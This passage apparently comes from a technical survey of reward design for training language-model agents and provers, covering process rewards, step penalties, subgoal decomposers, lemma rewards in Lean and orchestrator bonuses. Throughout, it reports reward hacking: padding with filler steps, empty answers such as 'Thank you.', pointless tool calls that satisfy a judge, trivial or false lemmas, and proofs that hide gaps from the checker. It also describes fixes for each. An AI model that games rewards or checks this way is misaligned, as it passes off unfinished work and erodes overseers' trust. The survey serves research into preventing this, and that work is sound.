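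Suppose an honest solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9. A padded version repeats an empty step three times after the second step. The table gives the total step reward for η = 0.8, excluding the reward for a correct answer.

| Solution | Sum of scores | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four honest steps | 3.4 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| With three filler steps that score 0.9 | 6.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
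| With three filler steps that score 0.6 | 5.2 | −0.7 | 0.9 |

Padding nearly doubles the sum, but Clip and Delta give no reward for it, and Clip penalizes filler that scores below the threshold. Averaging the scores would not be enough, because the better filler raises the average from 0.85 to 0.87, much as trivial subtasks raise a finish rate. When Gao and colleagues padded solutions, averaging still gave higher scores to those that repeated their last sentence often enough. Padding also increased the reward when a penalty was subtracted for each step.

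Both repairs prevented the collapse in training. Accuracy on MATH was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% for the correct-answer reward alone. Gao and colleagues then applied the combination to six models. The repaired step scores made little difference, changing accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points compared with the correct-answer reward alone.

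Delta also gives the model a small incentive to add filler steps. The training method credits each step with the rewards that arrive from that step onwards. This total is the correct-answer reward for the last step, and the correct-answer reward plus the step's own score for any earlier step. A model that is ready to answer would therefore get slightly more credit for writing a filler step first. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive, because no step can then score above zero. Training with Delta alone was still stable.

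### From the sum to the minimum

Adding up step scores can also favour solutions that are too short. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained their process reward model on solutions that people had marked step by step. Its scores could be negative, so a wrong step lowered the total reward.

Cheng and colleagues give an example from training in which the model wrote three steps of preparation and then six steps of working, some of them wrong. Each step's credit was the sum of the scores from that step to the end. The three preparatory steps had credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while every later step had negative credit, so training made the preparation more likely and the working less likely. If the model had stopped after the third step, its total would have been 2.71, more than it received for attempting the problem. They found that models trained this way learned to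 think about the problem without solving it.

Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum, so a solution scores only as well as its worst step. Developers already used this rule when picking among finished solutions. PURE credits every step up to and including the worst one with the worst step's score, and gives the steps after it zero. In the example, this made all nine steps less likely, with the largest reduction at the first wrong step.

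To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum by multiplying each score by a weight:

weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The lowest score gets the largest weight, and as T approaches zero, it gets all the weight. They set T to 0.1, at which the padded solution in the table above would score 0.79 and the honest one 0.76, so padding still raises the score slightly. The gain is bounded because the weighted total can never exceed the highest single score.

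Cheng and colleagues tested both kinds of credit by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and comparing average scores on five sets of competition-level problems. Before this training, the model scored 39.5. With summed credit, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the score was around 30. With minimum credit, the best saved version scored 49.3, about the same as a model trained only on whether its answers were correct (48.3). On one of the five sets, the minimum-credit model reached the same accuracy as that model in about 30% as many training steps.

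### Solutions of one step, or none

When a solution is scored by its lowest step score, adding a step can lower the score but can't raise it. The same is true when step scores are totalled under Clip. Both rules remove the reward for padding and slightly favour solutions with fewer steps, since each additional step is another chance to score badly.

Cheng and colleagues saw a much stronger version of this, which they attribute to the baseline, the amount training subtracts from a reward to decide whether it was better than expected. In one version of their method, the baseline was the average reward per step in other attempts at the same problem, and training subtracted it once for every step. If that average is 0.1 and two solutions each earn 0.6 in total, the subtraction leaves 0 for a solution with six steps and 0.5 for a solution with one.

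The model learned to write its whole solution as one step, so the process reward model produced a single score instead of scoring the reasoning step by step. Cheng and colleagues fixed the problem by computing the baseline over tokens and dividing by the maximum permitted length, so the number of steps no longer mattered.

Another failure was harder to remove. Models trained only on process rewards eventually answered mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. A process reward model of this kind scores each step using only the text up to that point. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, and its score can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. With minimum credit, this happened at around training step 270. The process reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply, and Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used process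 rewards alone.

To fix this, Cheng and colleagues rewarded correct answers on about 800 of their 8,000 training problems and used only process rewards for the rest. Training remained stable, and the average score rose to 53.3. Most of that rise came from one problem set, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 60% for either reward alone. On the other four sets, all three methods averaged between 45 and 46. The added answers therefore did more to prevent collapse than to improve the best result.

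Even checking the final answer did not prevent padding. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on process rewards in a run with another model, training collapsed at step 365. A few steps earlier, the model had started writing long, repetitive solutions, which the answer checker rewarded because they still ended in the right answer. Giving these solutions no reward helped little, because the model began repeating itself in ways the repetition measure did not detect.

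### Rewards that only subtract

If step rewards can never be positive, a model can't gain reward by adding steps. It can still avoid penalties by doing less, so the design also needs a reward that the model can get only by finishing the task.

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version of step-by-step scoring. A stronger language model reads each failed solution and finds the first mistake. Training then discourages everything from that point on and treats the correct opening as neutral. Rewarding the opening might have let a model gain by writing a long correct passage before its mistake, so Han and colleagues chose not to. Across 12 combinations of models and tasks, the method did 7% better than GRPO.

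*HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies penalties to an agent that names its own subgoals. The agent works in text-based simulations such as ALFWorld, the household environment from the previous section. It proposes a subgoal, acts on it, decides when it is complete, and then replaces the detailed history of that subgoal with a short record. Because the agent both chooses its subgoals and judges whether they are complete, it could very easily exploit a positive reward for finishing them.

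Diao and colleagues give 10 for completing the whole task and subtract 0.1 from the score of a step in any of these cases:

- The agent proposes a subgoal that mentions no object or place in the environment.
- A subgoal ends with a message such as "Nothing happens", in an attempt that later succeeds.
- The same action produces the same result for the third time under one subgoal.
- The output lacks the required format.

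The table shows success rates for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with and without these penalties. ScienceWorld simulates simple science experiments, and VirtualHome is another household simulation.

| Training | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| With penalties | 96.1% | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| Task reward only | 90.3% | 57.9% | 57.0% |

The agent also needed fewer steps on ALFWorld, averaging 16.5 compared with 20.7. The penalties distinguish between failed attempts, which designers usually try to do with partial credit. The agent can't avoid the penalties by giving up early, because an attempt ends only when it succeeds or runs out of turns. A larger penalty of 0.2 sped up early learning but made later training unstable.

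The penalties do not prevent trivial subgoals. "Go to the table" mentions a real object and is easy to complete, so it incurs no penalty. The agent could also avoid the repetition penalty by declaring a new subgoal to restart the count. Diao and colleagues do not report how often this happened. But since declaring a new subgoal brings no reward, the agent would gain no more than the penalty it avoided.

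### Penalties that guard a positive reward

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) combines penalties with a positive reward for subtasks. An agent working on a software problem first explores the code and writes a plan in stages, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it and checking the fix. Another language model translates the plan into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and states what must be true at the end of each stage. Programs check some of these conditions and a language model judges the others.

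The steps in a stage gain reward if the stage meets its conditions and lose reward if it does not. The amount is 0.5 when the whole attempt succeeds and 0.2 when it fails, while the outcome reward is 1 or −1. Stage rewards apply only when every attempt at a problem failed or at least 75% succeeded, because the model learns least from comparing outcomes in those cases. The plan's text receives only the outcome reward, so the model gets no direct reward for planning easy stages. This resembles the classical rule for managers, although one network both writes the plan and carries it out.

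The agent can still try to satisfy the judge without doing the work. For example, if a stage calls for repeated attempts at a fix, the agent can run the same test several times. Wang and colleagues therefore added penalties for individual actions, using programs rather than a language model to check for them. The agent is penalized for repeating a command three times in a row, running commands that do nothing or only wait, running scripts that only print fixed text, taking no action in a step, and rerunning a command when nothing has changed.

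A penalized step gets a reward of at most −1, even in a successful attempt. Without the penalty, a step in a successful stage of a successful attempt would get 1.5, so the penalty lowers the reward most for the empty actions that would otherwise have earned the most.

Wang and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without the penalties, keeping everything else the same. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 44.0% of problems before training, 56.0% after training with the penalties, and 49.4% after training without them. The model trained without penalties quickly learned to satisfy the judge by printing text and rereading files, which almost never happened with the penalties. It repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training and made 18.7% more tool calls than the model trained with penalties.

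This is direct evidence that an agent will pad its work when it receives a positive reward for stages it planned itself. The agent added empty actions within its stages, but the experiment did not test whether it would also plan easier stages. In one task that Wang and colleagues followed through a longer run, the number of planned stages fell from eight to five as the model improved, so the model was not splitting the work into more stages. This result comes from a single task.

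### Fading out the step reward

A designer can also use step scores early in training and then remove them. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested this in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* with an agent that edits film trailers. Its four kinds of task are choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and finishing the sound and transitions. The agent has at most 100 turns in which to inspect footage, run editing tools and write files, and it scores zero if it never delivers a valid result.

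One language model scores each turn as +1, 0 or −1. A turn earns +1 if it produces new, relevant information or clearly advances the edit. Routine checks earn 0, and errors and pointless repetition earn −1. Fixed formulas and a different language model score the finished work. The credit for a turn is

credit = outcome advantage + λ × process advantage

The outcome advantage compares the whole attempt with other attempts at the same task. The process advantage compares the turn's score with the scores at the same turn in those attempts. λ is the weight on the step reward.

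Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates in three ways: on the outcome reward alone, with the process reward's weight λ fixed at 0.5, and with λ falling from 0.5 to zero between updates 20 and 30. With the fixed weight, the process reward rose throughout training, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. By the end, this agent was making 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 for the agent trained on outcomes alone. It ran out of turns or other budget in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3%. It often kept gathering evidence and never delivered a result.

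This happened even though training did not sum the scores over an attempt, so an extra turn brought no automatic bonus. The scoring rules also gave no credit for repetition. But a film clip nearly always has another frame to inspect, and each inspection can produce new information. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the step reward encouraged useful habits, such as looking at the footage, until the agent overused them and used up its budget.

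The table gives average scores on 81 tasks from films the agent had not seen in training. The fixed-weight score for ordering shots can be calculated from the other scores and the overall average.

| Training | Choosing | Ordering | Trimming | Sound and transitions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Outcome only | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
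| Fixed step reward | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Fading step reward | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The fixed step reward lowered scores on three of the four kinds of task. The agent did worse at choosing shots than before training, and about as well as if it had selected every shot. Fading out the step reward prevented most of the damage. The share of attempts that exceeded the budget fell to 6.2%, and the overall score was the highest of the three.

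Nearly all of the gain over outcome-only training came from the sound and transition tasks, where the score was 45% higher. Even the fixed step reward helped there. These tasks took about 65 turns under outcome-only training, compared with 32 to 38 for the others. Their attempts also had a more even mix of good and bad turns, which outcome-only training doesn't distinguish between. On the three shorter kinds of task, the fading step reward improved only shot ordering.

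Some of the habits continued after the reward ended. The agent trained with the fading weight still made about 100 tool calls per attempt, nearly twice as many as the agent trained on outcomes alone.

The timing of the fade may also be hard to reproduce. Zhao and colleagues chose the interval after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong, and they started the fading run from a copy of that run saved at update 20. They trained each version once. A designer with a new task would have to watch for the process reward rising while the outcome falls, which requires a reliable measure of the outcome. *Kimi K2.5* also fades its subtask reward to zero.

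## Decomposers rewarded by a solver: programs and formal proofs

Programs and formal proofs are easier to judge than film trailers because a computer can run a program on examples and a proof checker can verify every step of an argument. Researchers have used both kinds of check to reward planners for their subgoals, and one of these systems produced the clearest measured collapse.

### Subgoals as hints for a frozen synthesizer

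In programming by example, a system receives a few inputs with their desired outputs and must write a program that turns each input into its output. Zenkner and colleagues split this work between two neural networks. The planner, called the decomposer, proposes a subgoal, the output that the next line of the program should produce. The worker, called the synthesizer, writes a line intended to produce that output. The system runs the line, adds the result to its data and repeats.

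One task is to turn the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. The correct program subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them, so the first subgoal should be [7, −1, 2, −2, −1].

Earlier systems trained the decomposer only to imitate reference subgoals like this one. Suppose it proposes [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] instead. This matches the reference in three of five positions, so imitation training treats it as a small error. But the input contains two 1s, and this subgoal turns one into 0 and the other into −1. No single operation in the programming language can do that, so the synthesizer cannot find a correct line.

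Zenkner and colleagues therefore added a reward based on the synthesizer, which they had trained beforehand and frozen. They call the method Solver-Aware Decomposition. In the example, one training step could go like this:

1. The decomposer draws a subgoal at random from those it considers likely, say [7, −1, 2, −2, −1].
2. It also produces its current best guess, say the faulty [7, 0, 2, 3, −1].
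3. For each subgoal, the synthesizer calculates the probability of the correct line, "subtract 2 from every number". The reward is the logarithm of that probability.
4. If the random subgoal earned more than the best guess, training makes it more likely. If it earned less, training makes it less likely.

If the probabilities were, for example, 0.6 and 0.05, the rewards would be −0.5 and −3.0, so the random subgoal would score 2.5 higher and become more likely. In the same step, the decomposer learns to imitate the reference subgoal, and a small bonus keeps its proposals varied.

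This reward leaves the decomposer little room for exploitation. The decomposer controls only the hint given to the synthesizer, which has to find the same correct line whatever the subgoal, so the decomposer can't set it an easier task. Training also requires exactly one subgoal per line of the reference program, which rules out splitting and repetition.

### Training without the reference subgoals

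Zenkner and colleagues then removed the imitation and trained the decomposer only on the synthesizer's feedback and the bonus for variety. They used two collections of list-processing tasks, Deepcoder and Lambdabeam, the second of which has a richer programming language. The table compares the versions with and without imitation.

| Measure | With imitation | Without imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoals that match the reference, in training | 75–80% | 2–9% |
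| Correct lines in training, Deepcoder | 70–73% | 58–60% |
| Correct lines in training, Lambdabeam | 65–67% | 53–54% |
| Test tasks solved | 73.6% (Deepcoder), 64.9% (Lambdabeam) | under 20% |

The collapse came early in training and never reversed, but the synthesizer's accuracy on the training tasks did not reveal it, because that accuracy improved steadily. The decomposer had found odd subgoals from which the synthesizer could still recover many of the correct lines, but these subgoals did not work on new tasks.

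The test results with imitation are averages over five random seeds and varied by only 3 to 4 percentage points between seeds. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain so large a drop in the single run without imitation, though the exact figure could change in a repeat.

The design allowed a degenerate strategy in which the decomposer always proposed the final output as its next subgoal. The synthesizer had learned to find the next line from the whole remaining task, without a subgoal, so this strategy would give it the kind of input it had trained on and leave it all the planning. Zenkner and colleagues don't describe the collapsed subgoals in detail, but this strategy would probably have worked better on new tasks than those subgoals did.

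The collapsed decomposer also seems to have earned less reward than the one trained with imitation, since the synthesizer found fewer correct lines from its subgoals. Training on feedback alone got stuck on poor subgoals and missed others that would have scored higher, so the collapse does not show that bad subgoals earn the highest reward. Imitation probably helped partly by leading the decomposer to subgoals it would not have found by itself.

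### Imitation as an anchor

The synthesizer's feedback improved the results when Zenkner and colleagues used both signals. The next table shows averages on new tasks over five seeds for the two decomposers, which worked with the same synthesizer.

| Tasks and training | Subgoals that match the reference | Correct lines | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepcoder, imitation only | 79.2% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
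| Deepcoder, imitation and feedback | 31.7% | 87.2% | 73.6% |
| Lambdabeam, imitation only | 69.9% | 54.2% | 58.5% |
| Lambdabeam, imitation and feedback | 33.7% | 61.9% | 64.9% |

Feedback cut agreement with the reference subgoals by more than half, but the synthesizer found more correct lines. Feedback also raised the share of tasks solved when programs were longer than any in training, from 33.3% to 40.7% on Deepcoder and from 28.5% to 32.5% on Lambdabeam. On Robustfill, a set of text-editing tasks in which each line must produce the next piece of the output, both decomposers solved 94.1%. These tasks can be done in only one order, so the decomposer had no alternatives to choose from.

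The effect also appeared in a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, though in a single run. After equal amounts of further training, it solved 69 of 200 Deepcoder tasks with feedback and 61 without.

The synthesizer still did better overall when it received the reference subgoals directly, solving 94.7% of the Deepcoder tasks and 89.6% of the Lambdabeam tasks. But with the trained decomposer's subgoals, it solved some tasks that it failed with the reference subgoals, about 63 of 2,000 on Deepcoder and 110 of 2,000 on Lambdabeam. Almost none of these solutions matched the reference program. In one case, the reference program needed five lines, including a chain of subtractions, while the synthesizer used the decomposer's subgoals to find a different program with four.

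A fall in agreement is therefore a poor warning sign, because it happened both when training worked and when it collapsed. The number of new tasks solved distinguished the two. The imitation term lets the decomposer depart from the references but keeps it from moving too far from them. This term requires a correct program for every training task, and Zenkner and colleagues note that a new synthesizer would need a newly trained decomposer.

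### Lemmas and the composition check

Mathematicians often prove a hard theorem by first proving smaller statements called lemmas. Nagashima and Goc (2026), in *Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL*, give an example with two functions that reverse a list. One moves the items one by one onto the front of a second, initially empty list. The other reverses everything after the first item and then puts that item at the end. A direct proof that the two always agree gets stuck. The proof becomes easy with a lemma stating that if the second list already contains items, the first function returns the reversed list followed by those items.

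According to Nagashima and Goc, a good lemma must help prove the theorem, be provable, and be easier to prove than the theorem. "False" passes the first test, because anything follows from a contradiction, but nobody can prove it. "True" is easy to prove but doesn't help prove the theorem.

A proof checker such as Lean or Isabelle can test whether a set of lemmas is sufficient to prove a theorem before anyone has proved the lemmas. The planner writes a proof of the theorem that uses the lemmas, with the placeholder "sorry" where each lemma's own proof should go. If the checker accepts this, the lemmas together imply the theorem. This is a *composition check*, a test that the finished subtasks together accomplish the whole task. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) explains that the full proof follows automatically once a prover has also proved the lemmas.

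For reward design, checking whether the lemmas imply the theorem has a large advantage over the gated rule in the household example, which gives no reward until the whole task succeeds. A planner can earn reward for lemmas that would be enough to prove the theorem, even if the prover is still too weak to prove the lemmas themselves. Ten trivial lemmas earn no reward, because they don't imply the theorem.

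The other two conditions, that a lemma is true and that it is easier than the theorem, are harder to test. Nagashima and Goc describe tools that search for counterexamples. These tools can show that a lemma is false but cannot guarantee that it is true. The only sure way to confirm that a lemma is easier than the theorem is to prove it with less effort than the theorem requires.

### Credit for lemmas when the theorem fails

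In *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*, Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024) trained one language model both to propose lemmas and to prove them. The model earns reward for the lemmas it proves even if it fails to prove the theorem, which seems to encourage it to propose easy ones.

But the model earns that reward for *proving* a lemma, and its credit for *proposing* lemmas follows a different rule. The training weight for a proof that proposes lemmas is

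weight = γʰ × V(lemma 1) × V(lemma 2) × …

Here h is the length of the proof and γ is a number below 1, so shorter proofs get more weight. V is a second network's estimate of the chance that the model can prove the lemma. If the lemmas don't imply the theorem, the weight is 0.

Since no V can exceed 1, adding an unnecessary lemma never raises the weight. Splitting a lemma raises the weight only if the parts are much easier. If a lemma has an estimated chance of 0.5, then, leaving length aside, replacing it with two lemmas at 0.8 each raises the product to 0.64, while two at 0.7 lower it to 0.49.

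The formula alone would still reward a model for restating the theorem as its only lemma. The proof would be one line long, and the weight would be close to the estimated chance of proving the theorem itself. Dong and colleagues discard any example in which a single lemma directly implies the theorem. They also delete any lemma that the proof doesn't need.

With 16 attempts per theorem, this training raised the share of theorems proved from 40.8% to 45.5% on one test set and from 36.5% to 39.5% on a set of newer theorems. A model trained only on human proofs, without proposing lemmas, proved 43.4% and 39.4%, so the advantage was 2.1 points on the first set and 0.1 points on the second. About 38% of the lemmas proved during training were not in the original data, although some only rephrased known ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* also reports that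 reinforcement learning can train a model to break proofs into lemmas, and that the lemmas are useful as extra training data.

### Seed-Prover 1.5 and its minimum of three lemmas

Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, describe a planner called the sketch model. It receives a theorem and a proof in ordinary language, and writes a set of lemmas in Lean together with a main proof that uses them. The reward is 1 if the sketch meets all of these conditions, and −1 otherwise:

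- It contains at least three lemmas.
- Lean accepts the main proof.
- Its quality score is at least 0.7.

Language models assign the quality score. One tries to refute each lemma, and the sketch fails if any lemma is invalid. Another compares the sketch with the ordinary-language proof and judges whether the lemmas make the problem easier. It is instructed to reject trivial lemmas, lemmas that restate the theorem, and "proof by delegation", in which the main proof leaves the remaining work to a lemma with the same conclusion as the theorem.

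The judge also multiplies its rating by the share of the lemmas that the main proof uses. If the threshold of 0.7 corresponds to 7 out of 10 on the judge's scale, having one unused lemma out of four raises the rating a sketch needs before the multiplication from 7 to about 9.3.

The minimum of three lemmas does create an incentive to split lemmas. If a theorem has a natural proof with two lemmas, the sketch model earns −1 for that proof but can earn 1 if it splits one lemma into two. The judge might not penalize this, since its instructions describe breaking a goal into its logical parts as highly desirable. The incentive ends at three lemmas because more bring no extra reward.

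A published sketch uses five lemmas to show that a polynomial that is never negative is a sum of squares. Two of the lemmas contain most of the mathematics: one factors out a square to leave a polynomial that is always positive, and the other writes that polynomial as two squares. The remaining lemmas cover the zero polynomial, multiply the factor back in, and convert "two squares" into the theorem's notation. A person might have put these three steps in the main proof. We can't tell from one example whether the minimum caused these lemmas, and such easy lemmas add little work for the prover.

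A more serious weakness is that the reward for difficulty depends on a language model's rating. The sketch model's reward doesn't depend on whether the prover later proves the lemmas. In principle, the sketch model could learn to write lemmas that look easier than they are.

No published comparison isolates the effect of the reward, so the results don't show how well it works. The prover alone solved 359 of the 660 university competition problems in PutnamBench, and the full system solved 580. But the full system also wrote proofs in ordinary language first, broke difficult lemmas down again, and searched for much longer.

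*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that a language model's scores alone are not enough. Bodla and Yang used a language model, without training it, to score subgoals during proof search. With 32 attempts per problem, adding a reward for proofs that Lean accepted raised the success rate on a standard set of competition problems from 73.7% to 77.1% with one prover and from 81.6% to 84.2% with another.

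### Three attempts to cheat Goedel-Code-Prover

*Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) replaces the opinion about difficulty with a formula. The system proves in Lean that a program meets its specification. A single 8-billion-parameter model proposes the lemmas and then proves them.

The formula measures the difficulty of a statement by its *operator footprint*, d, the number of logical and program operations in it. In one example, a program has to find the only number that appears once in a list. The theorem that it always does so has a footprint of 18. One lemma covers the number that appears once and has a footprint of 7. Another, about the remaining numbers, has a footprint of 8. The score for a set of lemmas is

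score = v × max(1 − D / d(theorem), 0)

D = T × log(exp(d₁/T) + exp(d₂/T) + …)

The factor v is 1 if Lean accepts a proof of the theorem that uses every lemma and random testing finds no counterexample to any lemma. Otherwise it is 0. D combines the footprints of the lemmas. When T is small, D is close to the largest footprint, and when T is larger, each additional lemma adds more to D.

The table gives the score for the honest lemmas and for three attempts to cheat, with T set to 1 or 10 for illustration.

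| Lemmas | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: footprints 7 and 8 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| The same, plus an irrelevant lemma of 2 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| The theorem restated as a lemma | 0 | 0 |
| The lemma of 8 cut into two of 4 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

**A true but irrelevant lemma** doesn't imply the theorem by itself, so v is 0. Added to the honest lemmas, it would pass a simple composition check, because a valid proof stays valid when it has more assumptions than it needs. The rule that the proof must use every lemma blocks the most obvious version, though a proof can mention a lemma without needing it. In any case, the extra lemma lowers the reward because it always increases D, though at T = 1 the loss is too small to appear in the table. A model that could prove the theorem directly might add one tiny lemma and score 0.89, but it would still have to prove the theorem itself.

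A lemma that restates the theorem passes both tests in v if the theorem is true. But D then equals the theorem's own footprint, so the score is 0.

If a lemma of footprint d is split into k lemmas of footprint d/k, its contribution changes from d to d/k + T log k. The second term penalizes splitting. Cutting a lemma of footprint 8 in two gives a new total of 4.7 at T = 1 and 10.9 at T = 10, so the split raises the reward at T = 1 but lowers it at T = 10. For a lemma taken alone, the reward is highest when the number of parts is about d/T. In practice the penalty is higher, because each part has to repeat some of the assumptions and the footprints don't shrink in proportion.

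Splitting a lemma can be legitimate, since smaller lemmas are often easier to prove. But when T is small, the score depends mainly on the largest lemma, while a complete proof needs all of them. A prover that has an independent 0.9 probability of proving each of eight lemmas will prove all eight only 43% of the time. Dong and colleagues' product accounts for this.

### False lemmas and short, hard ones

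The highest-scoring exploit would be a short false lemma. For example, the statement that a list is empty and has a positive length implies any theorem, and its small footprint would earn a very high score. Like the unreachable subgoals in HAC, it gives the worker an impossible task. Only the random testing can reject such a lemma, and it tries at most 1,000 inputs, so a lemma that fails only in rare cases can pass.

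When Li and colleagues ran the trained system on three sets of test problems, random testing refuted at least one lemma in 32% to 46% of runs. Lean rejected 45% to 59% of the individual attempts to break a goal into lemmas. These failures may be mistakes rather than exploits, but without the checks the model would have received reward for many of them.

Counting operators can also underestimate the difficulty of a true lemma. Fermat's Last Theorem has a very short statement, but mathematicians needed more than three centuries to prove it. The count can also give no reward to a good set of lemmas. Among 32 sets of lemmas written by people, Li and colleagues found that the footprint fell in 9 of the 14 about program correctness and in none of the 18 about pure mathematics and other subjects. They therefore recommend the measure mainly for programs.

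The score was a good guide in that setting. On Verina, a set of 189 introductory programming tasks, a problem that the system proved had a better score than one it failed to prove in about 90% of comparisons.

Training on the score had a smaller effect. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate on Verina from 26.9% to 29.1% with one attempt per problem, and from 66.1% to 68.8% with 32. Li and colleagues ran this training only once and attribute most of the system's performance to the search and to earlier training on examples. Breaking problems into lemmas helped even with models not trained on the score. Gemini-3-Flash solved 19.6% of the tasks by writing whole proofs and 54.4% when GPT-5.2-Pro supplied the lemmas.

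The reinforcement learning lasted only 100 steps. The rise in success suggests that the model did not learn to exploit the score in that time, but a longer run would give it more opportunity to find the score's weaknesses.

### Errors in the checker and in the theorem

A composition check is only as reliable as the checker. Bodla and Yang examined proofs by a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that Lean had apparently accepted. Some were incomplete because they depended on a hidden "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing part of a proof. A known fault allowed a certain command to leave such a gap without showing the placeholder.

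The problem distorted the results on PutnamBench. With 32 attempts per problem, Bodla and Yang's search method appeared to solve 27 of 659 problems, but only 16 of the proofs passed the audit. With 128 attempts, the number fell from 44 to 25. The audit also reduced the count for ordinary sampling from the same model, from 13 to 9 with 32 attempts and from 18 to 10 with 128. Two other provers produced no proofs that failed the audit.

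The audit is simple because Lean can list every axiom a finished proof depends on, including the one that "sorry" uses. Li and colleagues accept only proofs that rely on three standard axioms. A training system that rewards lemmas needs the same precaution, because it allows placeholders while the planner is working and must confirm that none remain at the end.

The check also takes the theorem as given. In Li and colleagues' tests, random inputs refuted 47 of the 427 original goals, so either the program or its specification was wrong. The Seed-Prover team found that its system had proved trivial or simplified versions of some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because the Lean statements did not match the intended problems. In such cases the lemmas do prove the theorem as stated. The team left these proofs out of its results.

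### Why few tasks have a composition check

A composition check needs exact statements of the goal and of what each subtask will achieve, and a reliable way to derive the goal from the subtask statements before the work is done. Mathematics provides all of this. Program verification does too, once someone has written the specification in a formal language, which is often difficult.

Even in programming by example, where running the finished program on the examples is a good test of the whole task, the system has no test of whether a list of subgoals would lead to the answer. It also never compares the output of a line with the subgoal that prompted it. Systems that write their own conjectures for practice often have no fixed theorem for a new conjecture to support.

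In most practical tasks, work on one subtask can also undo another. A proved lemma stays true whatever happens in the rest of the proof, but a robot cleaning the kitchen can carry mud back into a hall it has already cleaned, and a programmer's edit can break a test that passed earlier. A check for such tasks would have to predict how the subtasks affect one another.

A designer can sometimes test the final result instead, but then rewards become rare again, which is the problem subtask rewards were meant to solve. If a language model asks five subagents to research different parts of a question, no checker can confirm in advance that five good answers would make a good report.

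## Orchestrators that create their own subagents

Moonshot AI faced this problem when it trained Kimi K2.5, a language model that can create its own subagents. Given a large research question, the model acts as the orchestrator. It writes a set of subtasks, starts a subagent for each, and combines their reports. It can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls on one task, and nobody defines the subagents' roles in advance. Moonshot rewarded the orchestrator partly for getting the subtasks finished.

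### Kimi K2.5's reward

Training changes only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen copies of the model from an earlier point in training, and the orchestrator treats their reports as observations, much like search results. *Kimi K2.5* explains that the subagents are frozen because training both levels at once is unstable and makes credit assignment harder.

The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

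reward = λ₁ × instantiation reward + λ₂ × finish rate + task reward

The orchestrator receives the instantiation reward for creating subagents, and the finish rate is the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero over training.

Each bonus is meant to prevent a particular failure. In *serial collapse*, which Moonshot describes as a local optimum, the orchestrator does all the work itself although it could delegate. An untrained orchestrator probably delegates badly and scores better alone, so training would discourage delegation before the orchestrator had learned to do it well. Serial collapse resembles a single option taking over the whole task. The instantiation reward counteracts it by rewarding delegation early in training.

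That reward makes a different failure possible, *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task. Moonshot calls this reward hacking and added the finish rate to prevent it.

The only evidence for both failures is the developer's own statement. Neither the technical report's account of this training nor the announcement of *Kimi K2.5* gives their frequency or compares training with and without either bonus. The published curves show accuracy and the number of parallel subagents both rising during training. On searches that cover many sources, the finished system scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show whether the finish-rate bonus worked.

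### What a finish rate can prevent

The finish rate discourages orchestrators from collecting the instantiation reward by starting many subagents with vague or impossible instructions, since few of those subagents would finish.

Trivial subtasks avoid that loss, as they did in the household example. The orchestrator can ask each subagent to look up a company's home page and get a finish rate of 100%. The finish rate depends only on whether subagents can do what the orchestrator asks, although *Kimi K2.5* describes it as guiding the orchestrator towards "valid and effective decompositions". If a subagent's own report of success counts as finishing, the finish rate is also a weak check on whether the subtasks are feasible.

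Something else must therefore limit trivial delegation. Moonshot has two candidates, a limit on how long the work takes and the falling weights.

### Critical steps

Moonshot measures the length of an attempt in *critical steps*. An attempt consists of stages. In each one, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents that run at the same time. The stage lasts as long as its slowest subagent:

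critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose an orchestrator has to look up 40 companies, and each lookup takes one step. Starting a group of subagents also takes one step, as does writing the answer. A subagent completes a real subtask with probability 0.8 and always completes a trivial one, which takes one step. The table compares five plans.

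| Plan | Subagents | Expected finish rate | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator works alone | 0 | – | 41 | 41 |
| Balanced: four subtasks of 10 companies | 4 | 0.80 | 12 | 42 |
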